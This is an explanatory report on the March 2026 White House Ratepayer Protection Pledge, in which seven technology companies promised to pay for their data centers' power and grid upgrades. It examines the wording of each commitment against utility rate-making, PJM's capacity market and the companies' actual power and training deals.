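# The White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026: what seven technology companies promised and what the text leaves out

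## How the pledge came about, and how electricity costs reach a household bill

The Ratepayer Protection Pledge is a two-page voluntary agreement in which seven American technology companies promised to pay for the power and grid equipment their data centers need, so that the data centers do not raise household electricity bills. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House on 4 March 2026. A data center is a warehouse of computer servers, and some now under construction will each use as much electricity as a city. Companies that run very large data centers for cloud computing and artificial intelligence (AI) are called hyperscalers.

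President Donald Trump convened the signing and introduced the signers: Ruth Porat for Google, Dina Powell McCormick for Meta, Brad Smith for Microsoft, Brad Lightcap for OpenAI, Matt Garman for Amazon's cloud business, Clay Magouyrk for Oracle and Gwynne Shotwell for xAI (Trump, 2026, *Remarks During a Roundtable Discussion on the Ratepayer Protection Pledge*). They signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), which has five numbered commitments on new power supply, grid upgrades, separate rates, local jobs and backup power. Trump's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), issued the same day, declares that these commitments "effectuate the national policy of the United States."

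Trump had announced the pledge eight days earlier, in his State of the Union address of 24 February. He told Congress that he had already negotiated it and that technology companies had an obligation to provide for their own power needs (Office of the Federal Register, 2026). Earlier that day, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks Vows From Tech Firms to Cover Data Center Costs* (2026) reported that officials were still pressing executives to sign non-binding compacts.

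### The pressures behind it

Electricity was getting more expensive as the November 2026 midterm elections approached. The federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) put the average residential price at 16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024 and 17.2 cents in 2025, and it forecast 18.2 cents for 2026. In November 2025, rates were higher than a year earlier in 46 states and the District of Columbia, Utility Dive reported from EIA data. Trump had promised in his 2024 campaign to halve electricity prices within 18 months of taking office, and Bloomberg Government's *Takeaways from Trump’s State of the Union* (2026) contrasted that promise with the rise in bills. *Trump to announce data center energy deals during State of the Union* (Picon, 2026) described electricity prices as a growing theme of the midterm campaign.

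How much of the increase came from data centers remains in dispute. Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) attributed the increase partly to inflation, supply chain constraints and overdue grid upgrades. The consultancy Charles River Associates found that average residential rates had roughly tracked inflation over five years, and it traced the largest jumps to wildfire spending in California and volatile wholesale prices in the Northeast. Its client was the Edison Electric Institute, the trade group of investor-owned utilities, which has an interest in the answer. Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* noted that the consultants still made an exception for the mid-Atlantic region, where forecasts of data center demand had helped push up a wholesale price that everyone pays.

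Demand forecasts added to the worry. US electricity use had grown by only 0.2 percent a year between 2010 and 2019, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures cited by EUCI, an energy-industry outlet. In February 2026 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body funded by utilities, estimated that data centers had used 177 to 192 terawatt-hours in 2024 and would use 380 to 793 by 2030. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.) Their share of national consumption would rise from 4 or 5 percent to between 9 and 17 percent.

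That range is wide because nobody knows how many planned projects will be finished. The low case in EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) counts most projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. The high case counts all projects in both groups, plus 30 percent of those in early planning. *Powering Intelligence*, a brief on the same study by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, cautions against treating announced capacity as a forecast of near-term demand. It also projects that data centers will use 39 to 57 percent of Virginia's electricity by 2030, so the national average understates the strain in some places.

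At the signing, Trump said that energy demand would more than triple by 2035. That matches a forecast for data centers alone. Microsoft cited an International Energy Agency estimate that US data centers would increase their electricity use from 200 to 640 terawatt-hours by that year. EPRI projects that total US electricity use will grow by 2 to 3.6 percent a year.

Meanwhile, towns had begun to turn data centers away. Inside Climate News' *Big Tech Signs Trump Pledge to Pay Data-Center Power Costs* describes opposition in Pittsylvania County, a rural, Republican part of Virginia, to a proposed data center with its own gas plant. The proposal did not go ahead. In South Memphis, Tennessee, residents protested against an xAI complex, accusing the company of running gas turbines there without permits. At the signing, Trump told the executives that they needed "some PR help" because people believed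 a new data center meant a higher electricity bill.

### The January promises

Two of the signatories had already made much the same promise on their own. On 13 January 2026 Microsoft launched its Community-First AI Infrastructure program, with commitments on electricity, water, jobs, local taxes and training. On electricity, the company said it would ask utilities and state regulators to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers, and would pay for the transmission and substation work the centers required. It pointed to Wisconsin, where it supported a proposed rate for "Very Large Customers". It also said that asking the public to help pay because AI will benefit everyone would be unfair when technology companies are so profitable, and "politically unrealistic".

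OpenAI followed on 20 January with *Stargate Community* (2026), a post about Stargate, its program of data center campuses. The company committed to "paying our own way on energy", in a form that would vary by site. In Wisconsin, its partners were working with the local utility on new generation, including solar power and battery storage, and were to cover all of the power infrastructure investment through a dedicated rate. In Michigan, they planned to run the campus mainly on the local utility's existing plants and pay for new battery storage. In Texas, a partner planned to build generation for most of the campus's needs. Anthropic, which did not sign the pledge, published its own commitment in February.

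Between the two company announcements came a government one. On 15 January the National Energy Dominance Council, a White House body under Interior Secretary Doug Burgum and Energy Secretary Chris Wright, signed a Statement of Principles with the governors of 13 states. It concerned PJM, the grid operator for all or part of those states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and for Washington, D.C. As National Governors Association's *Governors Collaborate to Ensure Regional Energy Affordability* sets out, the signers urged PJM to:

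- hold an emergency auction by September 2026 that would guarantee new power plants 15 years of payments;
- direct the cost toward data centers that had neither secured their own power nor agreed to cut their use when supply was short;
- extend existing limits on auction prices;
- count only firmly committed projects in its demand forecasts;
- finish studies of new grid connections within 150 days;
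- reform its regular auction in time for May 2027.

The Statement was not binding, but the Department of the Interior's *National Energy Dominance Council Announces Landmark Agreement to Restore Grid Reliability* (2026) presented it as a deal for more than $15 billion of new generation, which "a coalition of leading technology companies" had committed to fund. The department did not name the companies. When seven companies signed the pledge in March, the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* listed the January intervention among the president's earlier steps on energy costs.

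### What a household bill pays for

A household's electricity bill covers generation (producing power), transmission (moving it long distances at high voltage) and distribution (delivering it to the house at lower voltage). A large data center usually takes its power at high voltage and makes little use of the distribution wires, but it does need generation and a line to connect it to the grid. It may also require a network upgrade, which is work on the shared high-voltage grid. The data center is the obvious customer to charge for its connecting line, but people argue about who should pay for a network upgrade because it may serve a whole region for decades.

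Most of these costs reach customers through a utility with a monopoly on delivering power in its territory. Martin and Peskoe (2025), in *Extracting Profits from the Public*, a Harvard Law School paper, explain how such a company gets its money back. In a proceeding called a rate case, it opens its accounts to the state utility commission, the state body that approves the rates a private utility charges its customers. From those accounts the utility works out its revenue requirement, the total it needs to collect:

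revenue requirement = operating expenses + depreciation + (allowed rate of return × investment not yet recovered)

The last term is the utility's profit. Suppose a utility builds a $100 million substation and the commission allows a 9 percent return. In the first year, customers pay the utility a $9 million return plus part of the $100 million itself. A utility therefore has a reason to welcome customers who require a lot of new construction.

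The utility next divides the total among customer classes, usually residential, commercial and industrial, whose members use power in similar ways. Each class gets a tariff, a published set of rates and terms. Anyone who pays these regulated rates, household or business, is a ratepayer. Households tend to pay the most per kilowatt-hour because a utility has to run many miles of local wire to reach homes that each use little power.

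Regulators divide the total according to cost causation, the principle that whoever causes a cost should pay it. They apply it through cost allocation, which decides what share of a cost each group of customers pays and leaves a lot of room for argument. For example, a hypothetical utility has $100 million a year in shared grid costs. Households use 40 percent of its energy over the year but account for 50 percent of demand in the busiest hour, when everyone's air conditioning is on. Data centers run day and night, so they use 30 percent of the energy but account for only 20 percent of the peak. If the commission divides the cost by annual energy, households pay $40 million and data centers $30 million. If it divides by peak demand, households pay $50 million and data centers $20 million. Both methods have respectable defenders, and Martin and Peskoe observe that each party to a rate case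 tends to sponsor the study that favors it. They are critics of utilities' deals with data centers, but they can quote older authorities in the field who admitted that no objective standard exists.

EPRI (2026) argues that new demand can lower average electricity prices by spreading the system's fixed costs over more kilowatt-hours. If a utility has $1 billion of fixed costs and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, those costs come to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center that buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours lowers that to 8.3 cents. But if serving the data center requires $300 million a year of new equipment, and all customers share that cost, the figure rises to 10.8 cents. EPRI therefore concludes that the benefit depends on rate design and on whether new customers cover their own costs and risks.

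A utility recovers the cost of a substation over decades, but the data center it was built for may close before then or use far less power than its owner forecast. The remaining ratepayers may then have to cover the unpaid cost, known as a stranded cost. Many utilities now propose a large-load tariff, a published set of rates and contract terms for very large new customers. It often includes a minimum charge, which the customer owes for reserved power whether or not it uses any.

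### Owned plants and bought power

In some states, the utility owns its power plants. It builds them with the commission's approval and recovers their cost through rates, as it does for its wires. In other states, utilities mostly deliver power that they or competing suppliers buy from independent plant owners in a wholesale market. A buyer that acts for customers in this market is called a load-serving entity. According to EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026), retail charges are still based mainly on rates that state regulators approve, but in a number of states competing retailers sell electricity at market-based prices.

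PJM runs the largest of these wholesale markets, which serves more than 65 million people. One part of it trades electricity itself, and another, the capacity market, is an auction that pays power plants to be available in a future year. The cost is passed on to customers. PJM estimates how much capacity the region will need at peak demand, plus a reserve. Plant owners offer their capacity at a price, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. The last accepted offer broadly sets the price paid to every accepted plant.

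When all buyers pay the same price, a new customer can raise costs for people whose own use has not changed. For example, an auction that buys 100,000 megawatts at $100 per megawatt per day costs $10 million a day. If data centers add 5,000 megawatts of demand and the price rises to $150, they pay $750,000 a day for their own share, while everyone else pays $15 million for the same 100,000 megawatts. The extra $5 million comes from a wholesale price effect, which is a rise in the market price everyone pays when new demand outruns supply. This happens even if the data centers pay for every wire and substation they use. The Congressional Research Service's *PJM's Electric Capacity Market* (2025) describes a nearly tenfold jump in PJM's actual auction price in July 2024.

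Additional supply can hold the price down. Generation counts as additional if it would not have existed, or would have closed, without the data center's money. A company that signs a contract with a plant already running and in no danger of closing takes power that others were using, and the region remains as short of power as before.

A jump in the capacity price raises household bills more when the utility owns no power plants, because it passes the cost directly to customers. In Maryland and Pennsylvania, where most utilities own no plants, residential rates rose 18.4 and 17.5 percent in the year to October 2025, the largest increases in the country, according to the Charles River study that Power Magazine cited. Customers of Dominion Energy, which owns plants in Virginia, saw only minor effects on their bills. Owning plants does not protect customers from every increase, though. By February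 2026, the average electricity price across all Virginia customers, including businesses, was 26.3 percent higher than a year earlier, according to EIA data that Facilities Dive (2026) reported.

Auction prices also take time to reach household bills. PJM's independent market monitor, Joseph Bowring, told Inside Climate News that even if companies, utilities and regulators carried out the pledge immediately, it would not affect bills for about two years, because the next auction covered the year beginning in 2028.

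### Who sets which price

The federal government and the states share authority over these costs. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, including the rules of PJM's auctions. State commissions approve the retail rates that appear on household bills. The law firm Perkins Coie's analysis, *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*, concludes that carrying out the pledge will require coordination between federal and state authorities.

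The emergency auction from the January Statement is an example. PJM has to file changes to its market rules with FERC, as it did in February 2026 to extend the limits on auction prices. In July its board decided how to divide the cost of the new power. PJM (2026) sets each area's share of the cost equal to its share of the forecast growth in demand between the summers of 2026 and 2028, and bills the load-serving entities there. The share stays fixed for 15 years, even if some of the expected data centers never open.

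PJM can charge load-serving entities, but its board acknowledged in a letter quoted by the American Public Power Association that it has no jurisdiction to allocate retail costs directly to individual data centers. Latham & Watkins' *US Data Center Demand* (2026) explains that state law determines whether data centers or households pay the load-serving entity's new charge. For that reason, the governors had agreed in January to use their own powers so that their commissions would assign the cost to new data centers and protect residential customers.

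Neither the White House nor a technology company sets rates at any point along this route. The president nominates FERC's commissioners, and four of them sat in the audience at the signing while Wright urged them to approve projects faster. Governors appoint state commissioners in most states, and voters elect them in ten. A company can build its own plant, negotiate with a utility, or argue in a rate case for a higher charge on itself, but the commission has to approve the result.

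## The five commitments as written

The pledge opens with some background and a call from President Trump for technology companies to "build, bring, or buy all of the energy" their data centers need and to pay its full cost, "no matter what". The companies' own promises are narrower. The signatories "agree to protect American consumers from price hikes" caused by data centers, and to lower consumers' electricity costs "in the long term". Five numbered commitments follow. The White House text splits each into a duty, labeled WHAT, and a reason, labeled WHY.

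The stated reasons for the commitments are often broader than the duties. For example, the reason given for paying for delivery upgrades is that data centers can then "benefit all ratepayers and the grid", but a company keeps this commitment by paying for the upgrades, whether or not anyone else benefits.

The words "including by" connect the general promise to the five commitments, which suggests the five are not a complete list of what the companies owe consumers. A signatory could keep all five and still break the general promise if its data centers raised prices in some other way, such as through the wholesale market.

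### Three versions of the main promise

The White House published a proclamation and a fact sheet on the day of the signing, and their wording differs from the pledge's. The companies "agree to protect" consumers in the pledge, while in the proclamation they "guarantee that data centers' energy needs will not increase household electricity costs". The fact sheet credits Trump with bringing the companies together to sign, "ensuring they protect Americans from electricity price hikes".

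Critics have objected to the first of these verbs. CEPR's *Expose the Heist*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, compares the companies to executives who might agree that products harmful to teenagers are a bad idea and then push them on teenagers anyway. The comparison is a little unfair, because agreeing that something is bad is an opinion, while agreeing to do something is a promise. CEPR's objection that the pledge has no means of enforcement is stronger.

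"Guarantee" is a stronger word because it concerns the result. If a company paid for new power plants and household bills rose anyway because of its data centers, it would have broken a guarantee that bills would not rise, but if it had only agreed to protect consumers, it could cite the plants as evidence that it had tried. "Ensuring" is stronger still because it presents the protection as something the signing has already achieved. However, the companies signed only the pledge. The proclamation is Trump's description of what they promised, and its legal force is a separate question.

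The wording also varies on who is protected. The pledge refers to "American consumers", which would normally include a small business that buys electricity, but the commitment on delivery upgrades mentions only "the ordinary household". The proclamation's guarantee covers household costs "for American citizens". Read literally, that excludes small businesses and families of permanent residents, although utilities do not set rates by citizenship. The fact sheet uses both "Americans" and "American households". None of the three documents contains an express promise by the companies to protect all ratepayers, although Power Magazine summarized the deal as protecting "residential or commercial ratepayers".

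This difference could cost some customers money. Suppose a data center adds $30 million a year to a utility's costs, and the state utility commission charges $20 million to the data center and the other $10 million to shops and factories. The guarantee in the proclamation still holds, because households pay nothing extra.

The promise to lower costs in the long term does not appear in the proclamation. In the fact sheet, it becomes a statement that the pledge "contributes to lower electricity costs". The pledge gives no date for the long term and no starting price for measuring a reduction.

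### Power supply

Under Commitment 1, the companies promise to "build, bring, or buy" the generation and electricity needed for "their new energy demands" and to pay the full cost.

The word "new" in the pledge leaves out the power that a company's data centers were already using. If a company's data centers draw 1,000 megawatts and it opens another that draws 500, the pledge covers only the 500. The proclamation uses the phrase "their energy demands", without "new", which would cover all 1,500. Neither document sets a date separating old demand from new, so it is unclear how to treat a data center that was half built in March 2026, or one that was open but not yet running at full power.

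Because the commitment lets companies "buy" power, a company can meet it by signing a contract with a plant hundreds of miles away and taking its electricity from the grid like any other customer. The pledge is commonly misread as requiring each data center to have its own power plant, and the stated reason for the commitment, that it "advances self-sufficiency", may encourage this. The text does not define "bring", which could cover a plant that a partner builds for the company.

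The signatories use several of these methods. At the signing, Gwynne Shotwell said that xAI would develop 1.2 gigawatts of power as the primary source for its supercomputer on the Tennessee-Mississippi line, and would do the same for every additional data center. Oracle has arranged for a supplier to install 2.3 gigawatts of gas generation across several Texas sites. Google has contracted for more than 7.8 gigawatts of new generation on the Texas grid. All three approaches are compatible with the commitment if the companies pay the full cost.

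The plants must be "new or otherwise additive". Perkins Coie summarized this as a promise of "net-new generation capacity", but "otherwise additive" seems to allow some existing plants.

In Commitment 1, the companies also promise to add capacity for the broader public "where possible", which would mean supplying more than their own data centers use. The text gives no amount and leaves unclear whether a feasible but expensive project counts as possible. The promise is missing from both the proclamation and the fact sheet.

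### Delivery upgrades

Commitment 2 concerns the wires and substations that carry power to a data center. The companies promise to pay for "all new power delivery infrastructure upgrades" that their data centers require, including "adequate network upgrade costs", so that the expense does not reach households. "Adequate" is weaker than "all", and it applies to upgrades on the shared grid, the part of the bill that people argue about most.

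"Adequate" has at least two possible meanings. It could mean the full cost of every network upgrade that a data center makes necessary, or enough of the cost that households pay nothing. If a utility needs a $100 million network upgrade to serve a data center, the technology company would owe all of it on the stricter reading, but on the looser one it might pay $60 million and leave $40 million to business customers.

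The proclamation and the fact sheet do not mention network upgrades separately. The White House web page *Data centers pay their way. Ratepayers pay theirs*, published after utilities and developers had also joined the pledge, mentions them without the word "adequate". That wording would make a partial payment harder to defend, but it is not the wording the seven companies signed in March.

### Separate rates and unused power

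Under Commitment 3, the companies will "voluntarily negotiate" new, separate rates with utilities and state governments wherever they build data centers. They will then pay those rates for power and infrastructure "whether they use the electricity or not".

The word "voluntarily" suggests that the companies have not agreed in advance to accept whatever rate a state imposes. It also appears in the proclamation but not in the fact sheet, where the companies "will negotiate". Under either wording, a company can negotiate in good faith and fail to reach an agreement. The duty to pay applies to "these rates", meaning the negotiated ones, and the text has no fallback if there are none. Governors also left themselves some room, promising in a July addendum to the White House text to carry out its principles "to the greatest extent possible".

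Once a separate rate exists, the duty to pay it is one of the firmest in the pledge, and it resembles the minimum charge in a large-load tariff. But it covers only the power and infrastructure "brought online to service" the data centers. If a utility serves a data center mostly from plants it has owned for decades, the technology company could argue that little of the cost falls under this promise. The pledge also does not specify how large the payments must be or how long they last.

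### Local jobs

Commitment 4 is the only one of the five that does not concern electricity. The companies promise to invest in the communities where they build data centers, which includes hiring local people and "establishing programs to develop relevant skills". The commitment is not qualified by "where possible" or a similar phrase, but it sets no number of jobs, amount of money, minimum wage or minimum length of employment. It also does not specify how near a worker must live to count as local, or whether a contractor's employees count. A company that hired a few nearby residents and started one training course could reasonably claim to have kept this commitment.

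According to the fact sheet, the pledge commits the companies to hiring and training local people, "creating thousands of jobs", but the pledge itself contains no jobs figure. The proclamation mentions investment in local communities but not local hiring or training.

Google and Meta announced training programs when they signed. Power Magazine reported that Google promised to train 100,000 electrical workers nationwide, along with 30,000 new apprentices. *Supporting the White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (Corio, 2026), Google's statement on the signing, instead describes the aim as a 70 percent increase in the number of electricians in training within five years, through a program called the electrical training ALLIANCE.

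Google has since publicized a larger number in *Powering our data centers*, which describes a $50 million commitment from the company's charitable arm to help train 300,000 skilled workers in more than 20 states. That comes to about $167 per worker, so other funders presumably pay for most of the training.

Meta's program began on a smaller scale. On the day of the signing, Meta announced a four-week pilot in Ohio to train fiber technicians, who install the optical cables that connect a data center's computers. It developed the pilot with the state's two senators, Bernie Moreno and Jon Husted. Graduates were to receive a license and a guaranteed job offer from Meta, according to Power Magazine.

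In April, Meta (2026) announced LevelUp, a multi-year national version that the real estate company CBRE would run. Graduates were no longer guaranteed a job, but would have "the opportunity to work" at Meta's construction sites through its contractors. Meta brought back the guarantee in June, when it announced a $115 million academy for welders, plumbers, electricians and other trades, with free training and a promised job, according to Axios' *Meta launches $115 million data center job guarantee* (2026). Meta's *America’s Workforce Academy* page specifies that the job promised for the construction course is with a Meta partner.

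These programs are more concrete than anything in the pledge, but they do not closely match its wording. The pledge concerns the communities where a company builds, while Google's targets are national. An electrician Google helps train in one state is not a local hire at its data center in another.

Most of the jobs are also temporary. Meta, which operates or is building 27 data centers in the United States, counts more than 30,000 skilled trade jobs during construction since 2010 and more than 5,000 permanent jobs. That averages about 185 permanent jobs per data center, although some of the 27 have not opened yet. Corio claims that every job inside Google's data centers comes with nine others in the community. That figure includes jobs from growth in the local economy, so it cannot show whether Google has hired locally.

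Companies can also invest in a community in other ways. OpenAI had committed at least $175 million to local infrastructure and water restoration in Wisconsin, and xAI promised plants that would recycle water to protect the aquifer beneath Memphis. Both would seem to count, because the pledge does not define "invest".

### Backup generators

Under Commitment 5, the companies will coordinate with grid operators to make the grid more reliable. They will also make their backup generation available "at times of scarcity", to prevent blackouts in their communities, but only "whenever possible". The fact sheet omits that qualifier. The proclamation includes the promise to coordinate but does not mention backup generation.

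Backup generators are engines, often diesel, that keep a data center's computers running when the grid fails. They generally supply only the data center, not the grid, as Fortune (2026) explained, but they can still help in a shortage. Suppose a region can produce 100,000 megawatts and its customers want 100,500. If data centers that draw 500 megawatts switch to their own generators, demand on the grid falls to 100,000 megawatts and the grid operator does not have to cut anyone off.

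Air permits and fuel supplies can limit how long the generators run. A permit may restrict a generator's emissions, operating hours or fuel type. Diesel generators also need refueling, and deliveries may be difficult in the kind of storm that causes a power shortage. The pledge does not require a company to store a particular amount of fuel or to seek a less restrictive permit.

Diesel generators need air permits because they pollute. Wittenberg and Storrow (2026) report in *Data center boom collides with record heat, testing power grid* that Virginia has issued permits for over 8,000 of them at data centers in recent years. They add that many such generators lack pollution controls, and that a third of the state's data centers are within 500 feet of homes or schools. Running the generators may therefore help a community avoid a blackout but worsen its air.

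### How grid operators have called on them

The federal government had begun making backup generation available before the companies signed. On 22 January 2026, as Winter Storm Fern approached, Energy Secretary Chris Wright offered grid operators emergency authority to use it. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, applied for the authority on 24 January and received it the same day.

The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01* allowed ERCOT to direct data centers and other large customers to run their generators as a last resort. ERCOT could do so only during or immediately before a level 3 energy emergency, when a grid operator cuts off customers to keep the rest of the system running. The order exempted hospitals, 911 call centers, water treatment plants and similar sites. ERCOT had to report any use to the department within a day and list the generators involved.

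The department amended the order on 25 January. According to ERCOT's *January 24 and 25, 2026, DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026), the amended version let generators exceed federal environmental permit limits, but only after ERCOT had used nearly all its other options. The order expired on 27 January. Perkins Coie noted that Texas regulators are separately developing rules for connecting large loads.

PJM received similar authority on 26 January, as did the utility Duke Energy in the Carolinas. This allowed data centers in Virginia to run entirely on diesel in an emergency. Inside Climate News' *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators* reported that state environmental regulators would not necessarily hear about it.

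A PJM spokesman told Utility Dive that the grid operator was still working out who had backup generation, how quickly they could switch to it and how they were connected. Wright put the national total of backup generation at more than 35 gigawatts. Analysts at Capstone, a research firm, estimated only 9 gigawatts from federal data, and noted that some of this was already in demand response programs, which pay customers to cut their use of grid power when supply is short. Capstone called the orders "a political tactic" and argued that grid operators had no mechanism for switching the generators on and that most owners could not expect to be paid for running them.

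The pledge does not commit companies to register their generators with grid operators or to respond within a set time, either of which might have helped with these problems. When PJM next expected a shortage, during hot weather in May, it again applied for a federal order. It projected less than 5,800 megawatts of reserves for 18 May, according to the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026). That order again required generators to run if PJM called on them. It also left open the possibility of recovering costs through regulated rates, and the pledge does not specify who pays for the fuel.

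PJM obtained another order on 30 June, ahead of a heat wave. This one applied to customers that use more than 50 megawatts, FactSet (2026) reported. Demand reached 162 gigawatts on 2 July, the second-highest level in PJM's history, but the grid operator did not direct data centers to switch to backup power, according to E&E News' *Extreme heat pushed electricity demand to near record levels*. It relied partly on a program that pays large customers to use less. PJM had not called on the backup generators in January or May either, Wittenberg and Storrow found. In late July, the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, received similar authority, the American Public Power Association reported.

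The strongest argument for Commitment 5 is that companies could act earlier than these orders allow, since scarcity begins well before a level 3 emergency. But without a federal order, ordinary permit limits apply, and a company could fairly argue that running its generators beyond them was not possible. Some signatories have other ways to help. Corio wrote that Google reduces its data centers' electricity use during severe weather and at other times when the grid is strained. Shotwell promised that xAI's battery installation would hold enough backup power for the city of Memphis.

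The companies promised to coordinate with grid operators, but the pledge does not require their data centers to stay connected during brief grid disturbances. On 22 July, data centers in Northern Virginia that had been drawing 3.8 gigawatts, more than 2 percent of PJM's peak demand that month, suddenly disconnected from the grid. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reports that it was the largest such event in PJM's history. A sudden drop in demand can destabilize a grid just as a sudden loss of supply can, because the two have to match at every moment. PJM is now considering "ride-through" standards that would require large customers to stay connected during brief disturbances.

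### What each commitment requires

| Commitment | Measurable duty, if any | Qualifier | What is unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New power supply | Pay the full cost of new or "otherwise additive" generation to meet new demand | "New energy demands"; "where possible" for extra public supply | The date after which demand is new; where and when the plants must run; the amount of extra supply |
| 2. Delivery upgrades | Pay for all new upgrades the data centers require | "Adequate" network upgrade costs | Who decides which upgrades a data center requires; what share of a network upgrade is adequate |
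| 3. Separate rates | Negotiate a separate rate, then pay it whether or not the company uses the power | "Voluntarily negotiate" | What happens if talks fail; the size and duration of payments |
| 4. Local jobs | Some local hiring and some skills training, with no minimum | None | Number, pay and length of jobs; amount of investment; the meaning of "local" |
| 5. Grid resilience | None | "Whenever possible" | What counts as scarcity; how much backup power and for how long; who gives the instruction; who pays for fuel |

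## New power supply: what "build, bring, or buy" requires

Commitment 1 lets a company "build, bring, or buy" its power, but the pledge doesn't define these verbs. "Build" most naturally means that the company pays for a power plant and owns it, and "buy" that it contracts for the output of someone else's plant. "Bring" probably comes from the industry phrase "bring your own generation", which describes a data center that arrives with new supply already arranged, whoever owns the plant. The verbs overlap, but this matters little because any of them satisfies the commitment.

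In practice, companies use four arrangements:

- a plant on the data center's own site that supplies only the data center;
- a plant beside the data center, with a connection to the grid, which the industry calls co-location;
- a long-term contract with a plant somewhere else, known as a power purchase agreement;
- a plant that the local utility builds for the customer, who pays for it through a special rate, as OpenAI's partners plan to do in Wisconsin.

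A power purchase agreement often involves no delivery of electricity to the data center. Suppose a company agrees on a price of $50 per megawatt-hour with the owner of a new solar farm. When the market price falls to $40, the company pays the owner the $10 difference, and when it rises to $60, the owner pays the company $10. The owner sells the farm's electricity in the farm's local market, and the company still buys power for its data center from its local utility. The steady income helps the owner borrow the money to build the farm, so the contract can add new supply.

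That supply may be in the wrong place, though, because Commitment 1 does not require the plant and the data center to be on the same grid. The main Texas grid, for example, has only weak links to its neighbors, so a solar farm there does almost nothing for a shortage in Virginia.

### Which plants count as additional

The pledge requires "new or otherwise additive" plants, but a new plant is not always additional supply. Supply is additional only if it would not have existed without the data center's money, which nobody can observe. If a utility had already decided to build a gas plant and a technology company then contracted for its output, the plant would be new, but the region would have no more power than already planned.

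Perkins Coie concluded that restarted reactors, new gas plants and existing contracts with projects under construction could all arguably qualify. In *State utility laws are the primary barrier*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Devin Hartman and Kent Chandler read the commitment more strictly, as preventing companies from contracting with existing plants. They call it an "overcompromise" because electricity law normally lets any customer contract with an old or new plant. They give little weight to the words "or otherwise additive".

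Later in March 2026, signatories Amazon, Google and Meta co-sponsored *Bring Your Own New Generation (BYONG) Framework for Large Load Additions* (2026), a draft proposal to PJM from the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group. The proposal cited the pledge and listed the matters that PJM's rules left undefined, beginning with what counts as "new" generation. It also raised the question of how PJM would verify that a new plant matched a data center's demand while the data center was still growing to full size.

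### Gas plants on site

Generation that a company installs on its own site has the best claim to count as new supply. Examples include the power xAI promised for Colossus, its supercomputer in Memphis and Southaven, and Oracle's gas generators in Texas. Oracle's supplier, VoltaGrid, runs piston engines on gas from Energy Transfer's pipelines. Power Magazine reported that Oracle has also contracted for about 1 gigawatt of on-site gas generation in West Texas, and for fuel cells that Bloom Energy promised to deliver within 90 days. Oracle turned to on-site power largely because a new grid connection in Texas could take five to seven years.

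If these machines cover a data center's whole demand, other customers have as much power as they had before. The argument against counting them is that turbines and gas are also scarce, and Perkins Coie pointed out that the pledge does not address competition for either. If xAI buys a turbine that a utility would otherwise have bought, the region gets a new data center but not the power plant the utility would have built.

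Commitment 1 does not specify how long the new generation must last, and on-site units can also be temporary. Suppose a company runs a 500-megawatt data center on rented turbines for two years, then connects to the grid and returns the turbines. The data center would then draw 500 megawatts from the supply that other customers use.

Oracle ordered the VoltaGrid engines in October 2025, five months before it signed the pledge, which is a good reason not to credit the pledge with creating them. They still count as additional supply, because that test concerns the data center's money, and Oracle's money paid for them. The accusation that xAI ran turbines in Memphis without permits doesn't affect whether those turbines count, since an unpermitted turbine still produces power and the pledge sets no conditions on air pollution.

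### Restarted and running reactors

Google has agreed to support the restart of Duane Arnold, a closed nuclear plant in Iowa that belongs to NextEra. Although the plant is not new, restarting it would add to the supply because it was producing no power, so "otherwise additive" seems to describe it well. *A Pledge for Power*, a statement from the Clean Energy Buyers Association (CEBA), whose members include several signatories, lists the restart among Google's "net-new energy" while also calling the plant an existing asset. It remains unclear whether NextEra would have restarted the reactor without Google. If electricity prices had risen enough to justify the expense anyway, Google's contract would only have determined who got the power.

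Amazon's contract with the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is harder to defend as additional supply, because the plant was already running. The contract would count if Amazon's money kept the plant from closing. If the money paid for equipment that raised the plant's output, only the extra output would count. Amazon could also argue that the contract predates the pledge, which covers only "new energy demands".

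Amazon has agreements to develop up to 960 megawatts of small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build largely in factories. These would be new supply by any definition. But one of the projects is in Washington State, more than 2,000 miles from Susquehanna and on a different grid, so it could not replace the power Amazon takes in Pennsylvania.

Meta has announced 6.6 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2035 from Vistra, which already operates reactors, and from Oklo and TerraPower, which are developing new designs. Power from an existing Vistra reactor would raise the same doubts as Susquehanna, unlike power from a reactor Oklo has yet to build, so the total does not show how much new supply Meta is adding. The Electric Power Supply Association, which represents independent plant owners, endorsed the Vistra deal as a model because it keeps the financial risk between the two companies.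 That benefits ratepayers but does not affect whether the power is additional.

New reactors are also the least certain to be built. In August 2026, PJM removed a 750-megawatt Oklo project from its current round of connection studies, citing deficiencies in the application. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice* reports that FERC rejected Oklo's complaint in September. Meta may not be counting on this project, but a company that relies on an unbuilt reactor needs another source of power until the reactor is running.

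### A coal plant kept from closing

A coal plant that would have closed without a technology company's contract fits the definition of additional supply, just as a restarted reactor does. If a 600-megawatt plant is due to close in 2027 and a data center's money keeps it open until 2035, the region has 600 megawatts more during those eight years than it otherwise would have. The pledge does not require the power to be clean.

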